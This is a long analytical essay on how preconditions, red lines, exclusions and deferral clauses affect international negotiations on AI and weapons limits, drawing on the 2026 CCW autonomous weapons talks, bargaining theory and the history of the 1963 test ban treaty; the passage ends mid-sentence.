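# How preconditions and red lines shape the outcomes of international AI safety negotiations

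## What preconditions, red lines and exclusions are

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, states were drafting an instruction for a group of experts to "negotiate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that delegates had replaced it with "elaborate" by half past three on the last night.

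The conference brought together the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Any one country can therefore block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

In arms control, states often settle what an agreement may contain before they bargain over it, so arguments over a single verb are common. Some states rule out an outcome in advance, such as a ban, a pause or a binding treaty. Others refuse to talk until they have received a concession. Governments can do the same when they discuss limits on artificial intelligence, as they now do at the United Nations, in talks between the United States and China, and at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

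### Six devices

In ordinary diplomatic talk, people use either "precondition" or "red line" for almost any refusal. Six devices are worth distinguishing because they differ in who imposes them, at what stage, and what they take out of the bargaining. Several concern the maximal option, the most far-reaching measure under discussion, such as a total ban.

| Device | Who imposes it | When | What it removes |
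|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | One party, or a few | Before talks open, or before signature | The talks or the signature, until others meet the demand |
| Negotiating red line | One party, for itself | At any point | Every agreement beyond the limit, for as long as the party holds to it |
| Exclusion | The participants together, or whoever sets the agenda | Before substantive bargaining | One option, often the maximal one |
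| Entry condition | The states that sponsor the talks | Before the negotiation opens | The weaker options, and a full role for states that prefer them |
| Exception | The negotiators together | During drafting | Part of the prohibition |
| Deferral clause | The participants together | When they write the mandate | Nothing; it postpones the choice of legal form |

A precondition is something a party requires others to accept or do before it will negotiate or sign. It need not concern the subject of the talks. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that when the CCW's parties met in November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation, and that the states ended up meeting informally. Russia's demand was a condition for holding a formal meeting and did not remove any weapon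 from the agenda.

A negotiating red line is a limit that a party says it will not cross, whatever others offer. Outsiders cannot easily tell a real limit from a bluff, or from a delegation waiting for orders. In Geneva, the Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. That limited what the delegation could accept that week, but it does not show what Moscow might have accepted in return for concessions. Consensus makes red lines even harder to identify, because once one state has objected, others that share the objection can stay quiet. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both Russia and the United States.

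Exclusion means taking an option off the agenda before substantive bargaining begins. It often results from one party's red line, but it applies to the whole meeting. One Geneva draft referred to an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but the phrase was removed after Russia reportedly objected. This was a mild exclusion, since the experts may still propose a prohibition without being instructed to. A mandate with the words "no prohibitions" would be a strong one. An option that is absent because nobody proposed it has not been excluded. The final document seldom shows why an option is absent, but earlier drafts and minutes may.

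An entry condition is a goal that states must endorse to take full part in a negotiation. It protects the most ambitious option by keeping out states that would weaken it. The sponsors of the 1997 landmine treaty used one when they ruled that governments that would not endorse a total ban could only observe the negotiation. Whereas a state sets a precondition for its own attendance, a group sets an entry condition for the participation of others.

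An exception is a weapon, place or period that a treaty's prohibition does not cover. For instance, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests did not ban underground tests. Exceptions are easy to confuse with exclusions because both can leave the same gap in a treaty. A gap for underground tests comes from an exclusion if negotiators decide beforehand not to discuss them, and from the bargaining if they discuss them but cannot agree.

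A deferral clause is wording in a mandate that leaves the legal form of the result undecided. In 2023 the CCW's parties asked their experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands called this a "carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. States that want a treaty and states that reject one can both accept such wording and save their objections for later. The 2026 mandate also defers the decision. It gives the experts two years to draft, and Jurist reports that states will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after that.

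### Two meanings of "red line"

In writing on AI, "red line" also means a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines such lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". A campaign that began in September 2025 has asked governments to agree on red lines of this kind by the end of 2026.

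The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, whose contributors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, divides red lines into prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours. Prohibitions on use limit what people may do with AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for video surveillance. A prohibited behaviour is something the system itself must not do, even when a user asks for it. Candidates include copying itself without authorisation and breaking into other computers. A state can punish a prohibited use after the fact, as it punishes other misconduct, but for a prohibited behaviour it may also require systems to meet design requirements before anyone deploys them.

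The World Economic Forum piece says a good AI red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but it concedes that some of its own candidates don't meet these criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Another candidate, a rule against physical attacks on humans, would "possibly" exempt regulated military applications.

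Such a prohibition should be "non-negotiable" once states have adopted it, but they first have to negotiate its adoption, and at that stage an AI red line can conflict with a state's negotiating red line. The post on the OECD site lists lethal autonomous weapons among its critical examples of uses to prohibit. In Geneva, Russia would not accept a mandate that mentioned prohibitions on them, and under the CCW's rules that refusal was enough to keep the proposed AI red line out of the text. A government that supports an AI red line can also turn it into a negotiating red line by announcing that it will sign nothing without it.

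### How states make a treaty

A multilateral treaty usually starts with a mandate, an agreed text that sets out what a negotiating body may discuss and produce. Delegates then draft the treaty and adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not yet oblige any state to carry it out. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires all the states that took part in the drafting to consent to adoption. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

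Signature comes next. Where a treaty calls for ratification, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to the treaty's full obligations when it ratifies, and the interval gives its government time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, multilateral treaties commonly enter into force once a fixed number of states have consented, and some also require consent from particular states. A state that never consents has no obligations under the treaty. A government that loses a vote on the wording can therefore stay out, and a treaty can exist for years without the countries whose conduct prompted it.

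States can also join a treaty with a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or modifies the effect of certain provisions for the state that makes it. An exception, by contrast, is written into the treaty itself. Reservations must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty may forbid them altogether.

Whether an instrument is binding depends on what its parties intended, whatever they call it. States often call a text a "declaration" to signal that it sets out aspirations, as they did at Rio in 1992, though some declarations are in effect treaties. A protocol under a framework treaty normally contains specific obligations that put the treaty's general aims into effect. The Geneva conference settled on the word "instrument", which both camps could accept because it covers binding and non-binding texts.

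Voting rules determine whether one state's refusal can block a decision. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any participating state objects, but a state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. The CCW follows this rule by custom. A UN record of the convention's Second Review Conference includes a statement for the president to read out, affirming that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote. The Conference on Disarmament, by contrast, has an explicit mandate to work by consensus, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, while the Disarmament Commission need only "make every effort" to reach it on matters of substance. In committees of the UN General Assembly, a majority of the members present and voting is enough, according to a UN note on the Assembly's procedure.

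The choice of forum therefore matters as much as the strength of anyone's objection. In a consensus body, one state's negotiating red line can become an exclusion for all the others. If a majority decides, the others can go ahead, and the objector can only opt out of the result.

### Bans, pauses and conditional limits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as the technology improves, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. A treaty would need a proxy that inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computing power a developer used to train a model.

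Proposals to limit AI vary in strictness, and a government that rejects one may still accept another. A ban prohibits an activity indefinitely, as the EU's AI Act does with social scoring (rating people by their conduct). A pause temporarily halts some or all development of more capable AI systems. It matters whether the pause ends on a set date, by a vote, or on proof that some safety problem has a solution. A conditional limit lets development continue up to a threshold, where the developer must meet a requirement. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, according to a post on the OECD site.

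In practice, a conditional limit can amount to a pause. A developer that cannot meet the condition has to stop, and if no developer can meet it, all of them have to stop. A minister who says "no pause" may still sign a text that could have this effect, perhaps because it looks remote. The exact words a government has refused therefore matter.

### The question, and what would count as an answer

If states exclude the maximal option from a negotiation, the result may be more participation, less depth, an earlier agreement, or some combination of these. There is also a serious possibility that the exclusion makes no difference, since states may well exclude options that had no chance anyway.

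Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the Geneva result as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised it as a diluted mandate that delays prohibitions. Thöni was comparing the text with having no mandate, while the campaigners were comparing it with a treaty. Nobody can run a negotiation twice to test the alternatives, so the evidence has to come from comparing cases, and four outcomes make them comparable.

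The simplest is whether the states reached an agreement at all, and how soon. A mandate to keep drafting does not count as one.

Depth is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would do without it. It is separate from legal force. At one stage, the Geneva draft described an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Even as a binding protocol, such an instrument would have required little change from states that already observe that law.

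Participation is the share of the relevant states, or of the relevant activity, that an agreement covers. It can be high by one measure and low by the other. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, but the United States and Russia, two of the leading developers of such weapons, opposed a treaty mandate. For frontier AI, the share of activity is probably the better measure, because the companies that build the most capable models are based in so few countries.

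The outcome that takes longest to observe is what an agreement leads to later. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was a framework treaty, and two years later states used it to adopt the Montreal Protocol, which set specific obligations on ozone-depleting substances. A modest first agreement can lead to a stronger one in this way, or it can satisfy the demand for action and end there. It is too early to know which will happen with the AI summits, since the first took place only three years ago.

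## How removing an option changes a bargain

When states agree at the outset of a negotiation not to discuss a total ban, what they give up depends on the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every necessary party prefers to no agreement. They appear to give up nothing if one of those parties would never have accepted a ban.

An option outside the range of agreements that every party would accept cannot be the outcome, so excluding it removes no possible agreement. Excluding it can still affect who attends, how hard they bargain and which of the remaining agreements they choose. Excluding an option inside the range is a greater loss, because the parties might have chosen it. Governments seldom know which kind of option they are excluding, because each has a rough idea of its own minimum, can only guess at everyone else's, and has good reason to exaggerate its own.

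### Giving up the freedom to concede

The range of agreements acceptable to both parties does not determine which one they will reach. The economist Thomas Schelling explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that at any point within the range, at least one party would have accepted less, and the other knows this. Tactics therefore decide the outcome. The tactic that interested Schelling was giving up one's own freedom to concede.

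One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would do better to walk away. A seller who understands this, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, has to accept.

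Schelling mentions other ways governments can bind themselves, including public statements that turn opinion against any concession, and laws that limit what an executive may offer while the legislature is not due to meet. A negotiating red line of this kind moves the outcome towards the party that drew it, as long as the others know about it and cannot get it lifted. If both sides bind themselves, however, they may lose a deal that both wanted. In one variant of the example, buyer and seller send binding final offers by letter. If the letters cross, each has committed to a price that the other can't accept, and the sale falls through even though there were many prices that both would have preferred to no sale.

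Firm commitments usually rest on a principle, because few people will believe that a union could never accept less than an odd figure such as $2.07½ an hour. This may be why states so often draw red lines at words like "ban" or "binding". Such wording also lets a government back down later. After ruling out a ban, it can accept a strict limit by explaining that a limit is not a ban, and Schelling advises the other side to help it find that explanation.

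Negotiators can also remove options by narrowing the agenda. This protects a party against threats on unrelated matters, because delegates with authority to discuss only cheese and cars can't respond to a threat about some other tariff. But a narrow agenda also prevents trades. Schelling imagines two projects, each of which costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. The parties can't split a project or pay each other. A would never take on a single project, because it would spend 3 to gain 2. But if B can credibly threaten to drop both projects unless A does one of them, A agrees, because it then spends 3 to gain 4. A state may likewise accept a measure as half of a package even though it would always refuse the measure alone, so excluding the measure from the talks also rules out the package.

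A party sometimes wants to remove the compromise option. If it might give in to pressure and accept its second choice, it is safer when an early vote eliminates that choice. Only its first and third choices then remain, and everyone knows it prefers the first. The sponsors of the 1997 landmine treaty applied similar logic when they made a total ban the condition of entry.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's approach misrepresents the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, two cases he used to illustrate it, because it relies on microeconomics and an American Cold War view of the world. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing his ideas at work throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Neither the criticism nor his recollection establishes how often governments bind themselves on purpose. His 1956 essay concedes that an observer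 can seldom tell a calculated commitment from an accidental one.

### What a country will ratify

Many red lines come from domestic politics. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) treats negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement with each other, and each must then get it approved at home, which may depend on a legislature, ministries, interest groups and public opinion. He calls the set of agreements that would pass at home the country's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

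Suppose two governments are dividing 100 points, and each country would ratify any deal that gives it at least 30. The first country can then get between 30 and 70. If the second country's legislature raises its minimum to 50, the first can get no more than 50, and the second has gained from being harder to satisfy. If the legislature then demands 75, the first country can get at most 25, which it would not ratify, so there is no deal. Putnam uses a diagram of this situation to show that the same domestic constraint can improve a country's terms or prevent an agreement.

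The voting rule at home matters a great deal. The US Senate must approve treaties by two-thirds, so 34 of its 100 members can block one. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. Excluding the most contested element can help in such a case, because negotiators may end up with less if they include it and one country then fails to ratify the agreement. Putnam calls such a failure "involuntary defection", since the government meant to keep its promise and could not.

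A government that fixes its negotiators' instructions in advance can also rule out a deal its voters would approve. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of a country's voters prefer agreement A to no agreement, and no agreement to B. Another 45% prefer B to no agreement, and no agreement to A. The remaining 10% prefer B to A, and A to no agreement. Either deal would win 55% of the vote against no agreement. B would also beat A with 55% in a direct vote, so the government might instruct its delegates to accept only B. If the other country can ratify only A, those instructions prevent a deal that both publics would have approved.

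Putnam's main case also shows that outsiders can badly misread a refusal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of West Germany's output. Schmidt appeared reluctant to the end but privately favoured it, and he needed foreign pressure to get it past opponents in his coalition and the central bank. If the other governments had believed his public position and dropped the stimulus from the agenda, they would have excluded something he wanted.

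### Why longer commitments invite harder bargaining

Excluding an option may also lead states to agree sooner. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models the two stages together. In the first, each of two states holds out for the deal it prefers, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives way. In the second, they carry out the deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

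Political scientists had usually argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepts this for the enforcement stage but finds the opposite effect in the bargaining stage. When an agreement will last, better terms bring benefits for many years, so they are worth waiting for. A state that cares a lot about the future also loses less by conceding next year instead of today.

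The model gives a formula for the average wait. Let x and y be the two possible deals, measured by what the first state receives on a scale from 0 to 1, with the remainder going to the second. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r the rate at which both discount the future. If neither gives way immediately, then:

average delay = (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

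In Fearon's illustration, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The average delay before agreement is then one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63%. At a discount rate of 5%, the average delay rises to two years and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to about 39%.

The formula also suggests that removing options could shorten the delay. Suppose an exclusion eliminates the deals that most favour either side, so that the two remaining ones give the first state 0.75 or 0.25. The average delay in the same example then drops from a year to just under six months, because the states have less to fight over. An exclusion that removes only one side's favourite may also shorten the delay, but to that side's disadvantage.

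An expiry date is another way to reduce the stakes. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will be short-lived, so a pause with a fixed end should be easier to agree on than a permanent limit, if governments believe it will end. However, a short horizon also makes cheating more tempting.

These results have large caveats. The model allows only two deals, and some of its equilibria involve little or no delay. Fearon acknowledges that when states can offer compromises in between, bargaining theory gives no clear answer about whether a longer horizon delays agreement. He supports his argument with illustrations, not a statistical test. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967 only when the US executive's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that America should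 not give up its bargaining power for little in return, since the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles expected the Soviets to tire first, and a government that expects to pull ahead in a technology has the same reason to wait.

All this assumes that the states could enforce a deal. If they think monitoring is impossible, Fearon expects them not to bargain seriously, or to sign only vague agreements for political reasons. Excluding a ban would then make little difference, because governments would not trust a weaker measure either.

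### Consensus and the least enthusiastic party

When every state must agree, the most reluctant one has the strongest position. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 study of fisheries. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote him as saying that collective action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal assumed that decisions need unanimity, that states act rationally on the consequences they expect, that each cares only about its own gains, and that they consider the proposal on its own merits, without side-payments or pressure.

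If the law holds, excluding the maximal option does not change which texts can pass, because the reluctant state could have vetoed that option at the end of the talks anyway. The exclusion could still help if it brings in a state that would have stayed away, shortens the talks, or leads a government that no longer fears a ban to concede more on something else. It could also do harm, for example by letting the reluctant state get its way without having to object in public, or by ruling out an option that state might eventually have accepted.

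Reluctant states sometimes give in. In the 1980s, when European negotiations over pollution from large combustion plants required unanimity, Britain was the least ambitious member. The other governments compensated Britain's former allies until it stood alone, and it chose to make concessions. Hovi and Sprinz also report that international environmental regimes used unanimity or consensus for most but not all of the decisions in one database (79%). In later work, Underdal restricted the law to "pivotal" parties, without which an agreement could not work. A superpower is not always pivotal, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force without the United States.

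The order of votes can reverse the law's prediction. Two states might both prefer either of two plans to the status quo, while one favors the ambitious plan and the other the modest one. If they vote on the ambitious plan first, the reluctant state can veto it, knowing that its partner will then accept the modest plan. If they vote on the modest plan first, the ambitious state can veto it, and the reluctant state must then choose between the ambitious plan and nothing. Excluding a plan has the same effect as an early veto. It leaves the other plan, though excluding the modest plan can lead to the ambitious one only if both states still prefer that to no agreement.

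The outcome also depends on what happens if states fail to agree. Underdal assumed that they would go back to acting individually. But once a rule exists, failure to agree often leaves it in force, so the state that most favors it can block its repeal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were adopted, any permanent member could veto lifting them. A cautious government therefore has reason to resist even a weak first measure if it would be hard to remove.

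### Shallow agreements and high compliance

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn against reading much into states' compliance with a modest treaty, which its supporters can often cite. They were answering scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties, that punishment plays little part, and that most violations come from ambiguous texts or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs and his co-authors accept the compliance record but think that selection explains much of it, because states choose which treaties to make and mostly choose ones that ask for little.

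When countries can gain by cheating on an agreement, deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. In one model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. The deeper the cut they agree to, the more each can gain by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5% holds if each country answers cheating with two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on the model's utility functions and discount rate, but the relationship between depth and enforcement applies generally to agreements in which cheating pays.

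Difficulty with enforcement may limit how much an agreement can require before any party's red line does. If states could not have enforced a ban, excluding it loses nothing, and anyone campaigning to restore it would first need to solve the enforcement problem. A high rate of compliance with the resulting agreement also does not prove that the exclusion was wise.

The historical examples fit the argument fairly well. States reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious and suffered many violations. Oil tankers complied poorly with limits on discharges at sea for more than two decades. They complied almost perfectly with a later rule requiring separate ballast tanks, which port authorities could enforce by detaining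 ships, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. The penalty helped, but so did the change of rule, because inspectors can check a tank more easily than a discharge in the open ocean.

Downs and colleagues count even the Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing research that found it mostly codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. This complicates its reputation as a strong treaty that grew out of a weak one. But depth is hard to measure because it requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues call their own measures "quite crude".

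### Whether depth has to cost participation

The usual argument for an exclusion is that a less demanding treaty attracts more members. Downs and colleagues raise a version of this when they suggest that states might reach a deeper agreement by restricting membership to countries that will rarely need to break the rules. They say they do not know whether states must choose between depth and wide membership.

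Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments follows from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. Under that assumption, admitting a reluctant state lowers everyone's commitments to the level that state will accept. In Gilligan's model, members can take on different obligations, and the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems because the newcomer can make a modest contribution without the others reducing theirs.

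Later research further complicates the trade-off between how demanding a treaty is and how many states join it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are. A treaty could therefore be demanding in one respect but not in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group of states makes its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ so much, but not in follow-up agreements. Duration may also matter. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a choice between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived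 ones.

Gilligan's solution is limited when states compete. A country may be willing to cut its own pollution while a neighbour cuts less, but much less willing to give up a military or commercial technology while a rival keeps it. In that case, their commitments have to be similar even if the treaty allows them to differ.

### A worked example

In a simple example, an agreement's score is its depth, from 0 to 10, multiplied by the share of the relevant activity it covers. Two leading states will accept a depth of up to 4, and all the others up to 9. Each leading state accounts for 40% of the activity, and the others together for 20%.

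Under consensus, the leading states' limit of 4 applies to everyone, so the treaty's score is 4 × 100%, or 4. The other states could instead conclude their own treaty at a depth of 9, but its score would exceed 4 only if they held more than 44% of the activity (4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44). If they held 20%, its score would be 1.8.

A treaty can also influence states that never join it, through public pressure or because companies adopt its standards. To match the consensus agreement, the treaty of the willing needs another 2.2 points from the remaining 80% of the activity. The outsiders would have to behave as if they had accepted a depth of 2.75, about 31% of the treaty's depth. That is less than the 4 they would have accepted in a joint agreement, so a treaty without the leading states could be the better choice if its influence is strong, but it is much worse without that influence.

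Suppose one leading state will attend only if the parties first exclude everything deeper than 3. If they agree, the best possible score falls from 4 to 3. If they refuse and the state stays away, the other leading state still limits the agreement to a depth of 4, and the agreement covers only 60% of the activity, so it scores 2.4. The parties therefore do better by accepting the exclusion. Refusing would be better if the absent state held only 20% of the activity, because the remaining states would score 3.2 without it.

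| Arrangement | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All states, at the leading states' limit | 4 × 100% | 4.0 |
| The willing alone, with no effect on outsiders | 9 × 20% | 1.8 |
| All states, with an exclusion above 3 | 3 × 100% | 3.0 |
| No exclusion, and one leading state stays away | 4 × 60% | 2.4 |
| Different levels: leading states at 4, others at 9 | (4 × 80%) + (9 × 20%) | 5.0 |
| Different levels, with leading states at 3 | (3 × 80%) + (9 × 20%) | 4.2 |

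The state may be bluffing. If the chance that it would stay away is p, refusing the exclusion gives an average score of 4 − 1.6p, which is lower than 3 only when p is above 62.5%. The other states should therefore accept the exclusion only if they are fairly confident that the threat is real, and Schmidt's behaviour at Bonn shows how hard this is to judge.

Excluding contested options can lead to a better outcome if it saves enough time, even when every state would have attended anyway. Over ten years, an agreement at depth 3 that starts at once accumulates 30 points, while one at depth 4 that starts three years later accumulates 28. In this example, excluding the options is worthwhile if it saves more than two and a half years.

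The last two rows of the table follow Gilligan. When states can accept different levels, the score rises to 5. Even if the leading states go no further than 3, the score is 4.2, which is higher than the uniform agreement achieves without any exclusion. The wording of an exclusion could therefore matter more than whether the parties adopt one. A rule that no state will discuss limits above 3 lowers the score more than a rule that no state will have to accept them. This assumes that the willing states would still accept 9 while the leading ones do less.

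The scoring method is crude because it counts half the depth as half the benefit, which may be wrong for a danger that disappears only above some threshold. If no depth below 5 prevented the harm, both the consensus agreement and the one with the exclusion would be worthless, except as steps toward a deeper agreement. The method also leaves out the possibility that the activity moves to countries outside the treaty.

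### What an ambitious opening demand does

So far, an option outside the bargaining range has been useful only as something to exclude or trade. But psychologists have found that people's estimates tend to move towards the first number they hear, an effect known as anchoring, so a demand with no chance of success might still pull the final agreement in its direction. Excluding an option would then disadvantage the side that could have demanded it, even if the other side would never have accepted it.

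*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments with simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller. Whichever side made the first offer got the better price, and first offers strongly predicted the final settlement. But the advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information that counted against that offer, such as the opponent's alternatives to a deal, the worst price the opponent would accept, or their own target.

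Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2005), found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening figure and the outcome, so openings accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. The effect was weaker when negotiators were experienced or had plenty of information.

Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012), in *Starting high and ending with nothing*, found that extreme first offers could offend the recipients and end the negotiation without a deal. Negotiators took offence whether they had more or less power, but those with less power were more likely to walk away. Average settlement prices can hide this risk, because a negotiation that breaks down produces no price.

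Campaigners sometimes make the related argument that a radical group makes moderates look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants. They described a movement's moderate faction identically to everyone and varied the other faction's tactics and agenda. Support for the moderates rose when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect. This suggests that demanding a total ban may not make moderate proposals look more reasonable in negotiations, since the demand is an agenda rather than a tactic.

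Radical tactics can also backfire. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in *The activist's dilemma* that extreme protests reduced public support for the movements behind them. A group that both protests and negotiates could therefore lose more than it gains.

Applying any of this to states requires caution, because the bargaining experiments mostly involved two people settling a price in a single session. Diplomats work from written instructions, consult their capitals, and often know the other governments' positions from years of earlier meetings. Orr and Guthrie found weaker anchoring in similar conditions. But a new technology has no customary level of restriction to serve as a benchmark, so an early proposal may have more influence.

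Walkouts probably work differently between states than they did in the experiments. A state in a consensus body can block a proposal without leaving, and a powerful state may lose less by leaving than a weak one does, the reverse of the pattern among the experimental subjects. The findings on radical factions concern public opinion, not governments. The same effect could still reach a treaty through Putnam's domestic table, by changing what a legislature is prepared to ratify. But Putnam observes that publicity often draws in groups that mind less if the talks fail, which can shrink the set of ratifiable agreements.

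## Leaving out the full ban to get a partial one: nuclear tests and biological weapons

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up trying to ban all nuclear tests and agreed to ban those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1971, states that had been discussing a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons set the chemical ones aside and completed a convention on biological weapons alone. In both cases they gave up the full ban to get something signed. Treaties covering what they had left out came much later, in 1996 for underground tests and 1993 for chemical weapons.

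Supporters of partial agreements call them stepping stones. They expect these agreements to build trust, commit governments to further talks and make a full agreement easier to reach. The lost-pressure argument is that a partial agreement removes whatever had alarmed the public, leaving governments with little reason to negotiate a full one. The order of events can't show which view is right, because a full treaty may follow a partial one without having been helped by it. Better evidence comes from what the negotiators said, what revived the talks, and how states handled the excluded activity in the meantime.

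### The dispute over inspections

Public alarm about radioactive fallout built political support for a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs meeting in Geneva concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three powers then stopped testing, and on 31 October they opened negotiations on a comprehensive ban.

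The United States at first insisted on linking the treaty to progress on disarmament in general, but it abandoned this precondition within months. Verification was harder to resolve. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over the visits. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes resembled tests than the Geneva experts had thought. The data were wrong because US Air Force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

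That same month John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested banning only atmospheric tests until the verification problem was solved. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called this politically impossible, since the Soviets could then break off the talks and blame Washington. President Eisenhower nevertheless offered a similar partial ban in April. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it and called for a comprehensive ban instead, but he suggested that the parties agree on a fixed number of inspections a year, so that nobody would need to vote on each one. From then on, the parties argued mainly about how many inspections to allow.

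In the spring of 1960, the negotiators came close to a full ban on nuclear tests. They had agreed on a treaty that would exempt only small underground tests, which would be under a moratorium. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

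| Date | US figure, inspections per year | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| November 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | None needed for a partial ban | 0 |

The figures for 1960 and February 1963 come from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The US negotiator Arthur Dean explained the American numbers in a letter about his talks with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). He wrote that the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year, which implied 12 inspections, and the Americans were prepared to cap their demand at 20, enough for 100 events. Better instruments would leave fewer events unidentified, so Dean told Kuznetsov in November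 1962 that the number could come down to around eight to ten.

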